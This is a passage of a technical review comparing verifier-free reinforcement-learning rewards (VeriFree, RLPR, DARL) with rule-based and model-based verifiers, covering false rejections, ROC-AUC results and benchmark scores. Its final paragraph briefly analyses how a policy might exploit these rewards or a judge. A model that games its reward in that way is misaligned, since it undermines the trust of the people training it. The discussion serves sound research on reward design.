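Both rewards depend on a single stored string. Suppose the reference is 8/5 and three rollouts have reached the point where the answer begins. The first is about to write 8/5, the second 1.6, which is equally correct, and the third 9/5, which is wrong. The probabilities in the table are invented, and the RLPR column shows the reward before the subtraction.

| About to write | Probabilities of "8", "/" and "5" | Perfect verifier | VeriFree | RLPR |
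|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/5 | 0.95, 0.99, 0.99 | 1 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| 1.6 | 0.15, 0.99, 0.99 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.71 |
| 9/5 | 0.04, 0.99, 0.96 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.66 |

The second rollout falls below the group's average under both rewards, so the update pushes the policy away from correct reasoning. RLPR's mean gives this rollout a higher reward than VeriFree does, but it rewards the wrong answer almost as much, because the slash and the 5 are easy to predict once the program has filled in the 8.

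Gupta and Joshi conclude that VeriFree replaces the false acceptances of a model-based verifier with the false rejections of exact matching. Zhou and colleagues tested how much these false rejections matter by adding equivalent answers to about 12,000 MATH questions. A stronger model supplied the answers and Math-Verify confirmed them. The policy trained with these extra answers did slightly better. The test probably understates the effect of false rejections, because Math-Verify can confirm only the forms its rules recognise, and many MATH answers are plain numbers.

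*DARL* (2026) extends the reward to alternative answers that are consistent with the reference. It reports gains of 1.8 points on GPQA, 1.2 on Minerva Math and 7.0 on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination. These gains match the differences between its scores and RLPR's published scores. The largest gain is hard to attribute to better treatment of equivalent answers, since every answer on that examination is a whole number and 7.0 points is about two of its 30 questions.

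### How well the probability separates right from wrong

Yu and colleagues compared RLPR's reward with two verifiers on 50 general questions and 50 mathematics questions. People labelled eight responses to each question as correct or wrong. The comparison used ROC-AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct response gets a higher reward than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

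On the general questions, the rules had a ROC-AUC of 0.61 and general-verifier 0.69. Gupta and Joshi put RLPR's at about 0.90. For a verifier that returns only 0 or 1, ROC-AUC is $(1+J)/2$, so the rules had a $J$ of about 0.22 and general-verifier about 0.38. Such a verifier would need a $J$ of about 0.80 to match RLPR. In mathematics there was little room for improvement, since the rules already scored 0.95 and general-verifier 0.92.

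Probabilities from a model with only 0.5 billion parameters also beat general-verifier on both sets. The result usually appears in the reasoning shortly before the final answer, so the small model mostly has to predict that the answer will repeat it.

The advantage in training was smaller. These are averages over seven benchmarks in Yu and colleagues' tests:

| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
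|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 40.9% | 35.6% |
| Rules | 52.6% | 38.5% |
| general-verifier | 52.0% | – |
| VeriFree | 49.4% | – |
| RLPR | 53.6% | 42.3% |

The general-verifier row shows the General-Reasoner project's own model, so its training differed in other ways too. VeriFree scores below the rules here, but it did better in Zhou and colleagues' experiments. With Qwen3-8B-Base, it scored 67.2% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, compared with 65.9% for training with general-verifier. With the 1.7B model, the two were level.

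Part of the disagreement may come from scoring, since Gupta and Joshi note that the same method gets different scores under different graders. Developers who train without a verifier still need one for evaluation. Yu and colleagues used language models to score benchmarks with open answers because they found that rules made mistakes on them.

These rewards should be harder to exploit than a judge, because the policy doesn't write the answer that the program scores. A lone symbol or a stock phrase leaves the reference answer about as unlikely as before. Under VeriFree, the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, so no single phrase can make many different references likely at once. RLPR has no such limit, because it scores each token with the earlier ones already filled in. Yu and colleagues found that RLPR's reward barely depends on response length (average correlation −0.06),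 but they tested responses from a model that had not trained on this reward.
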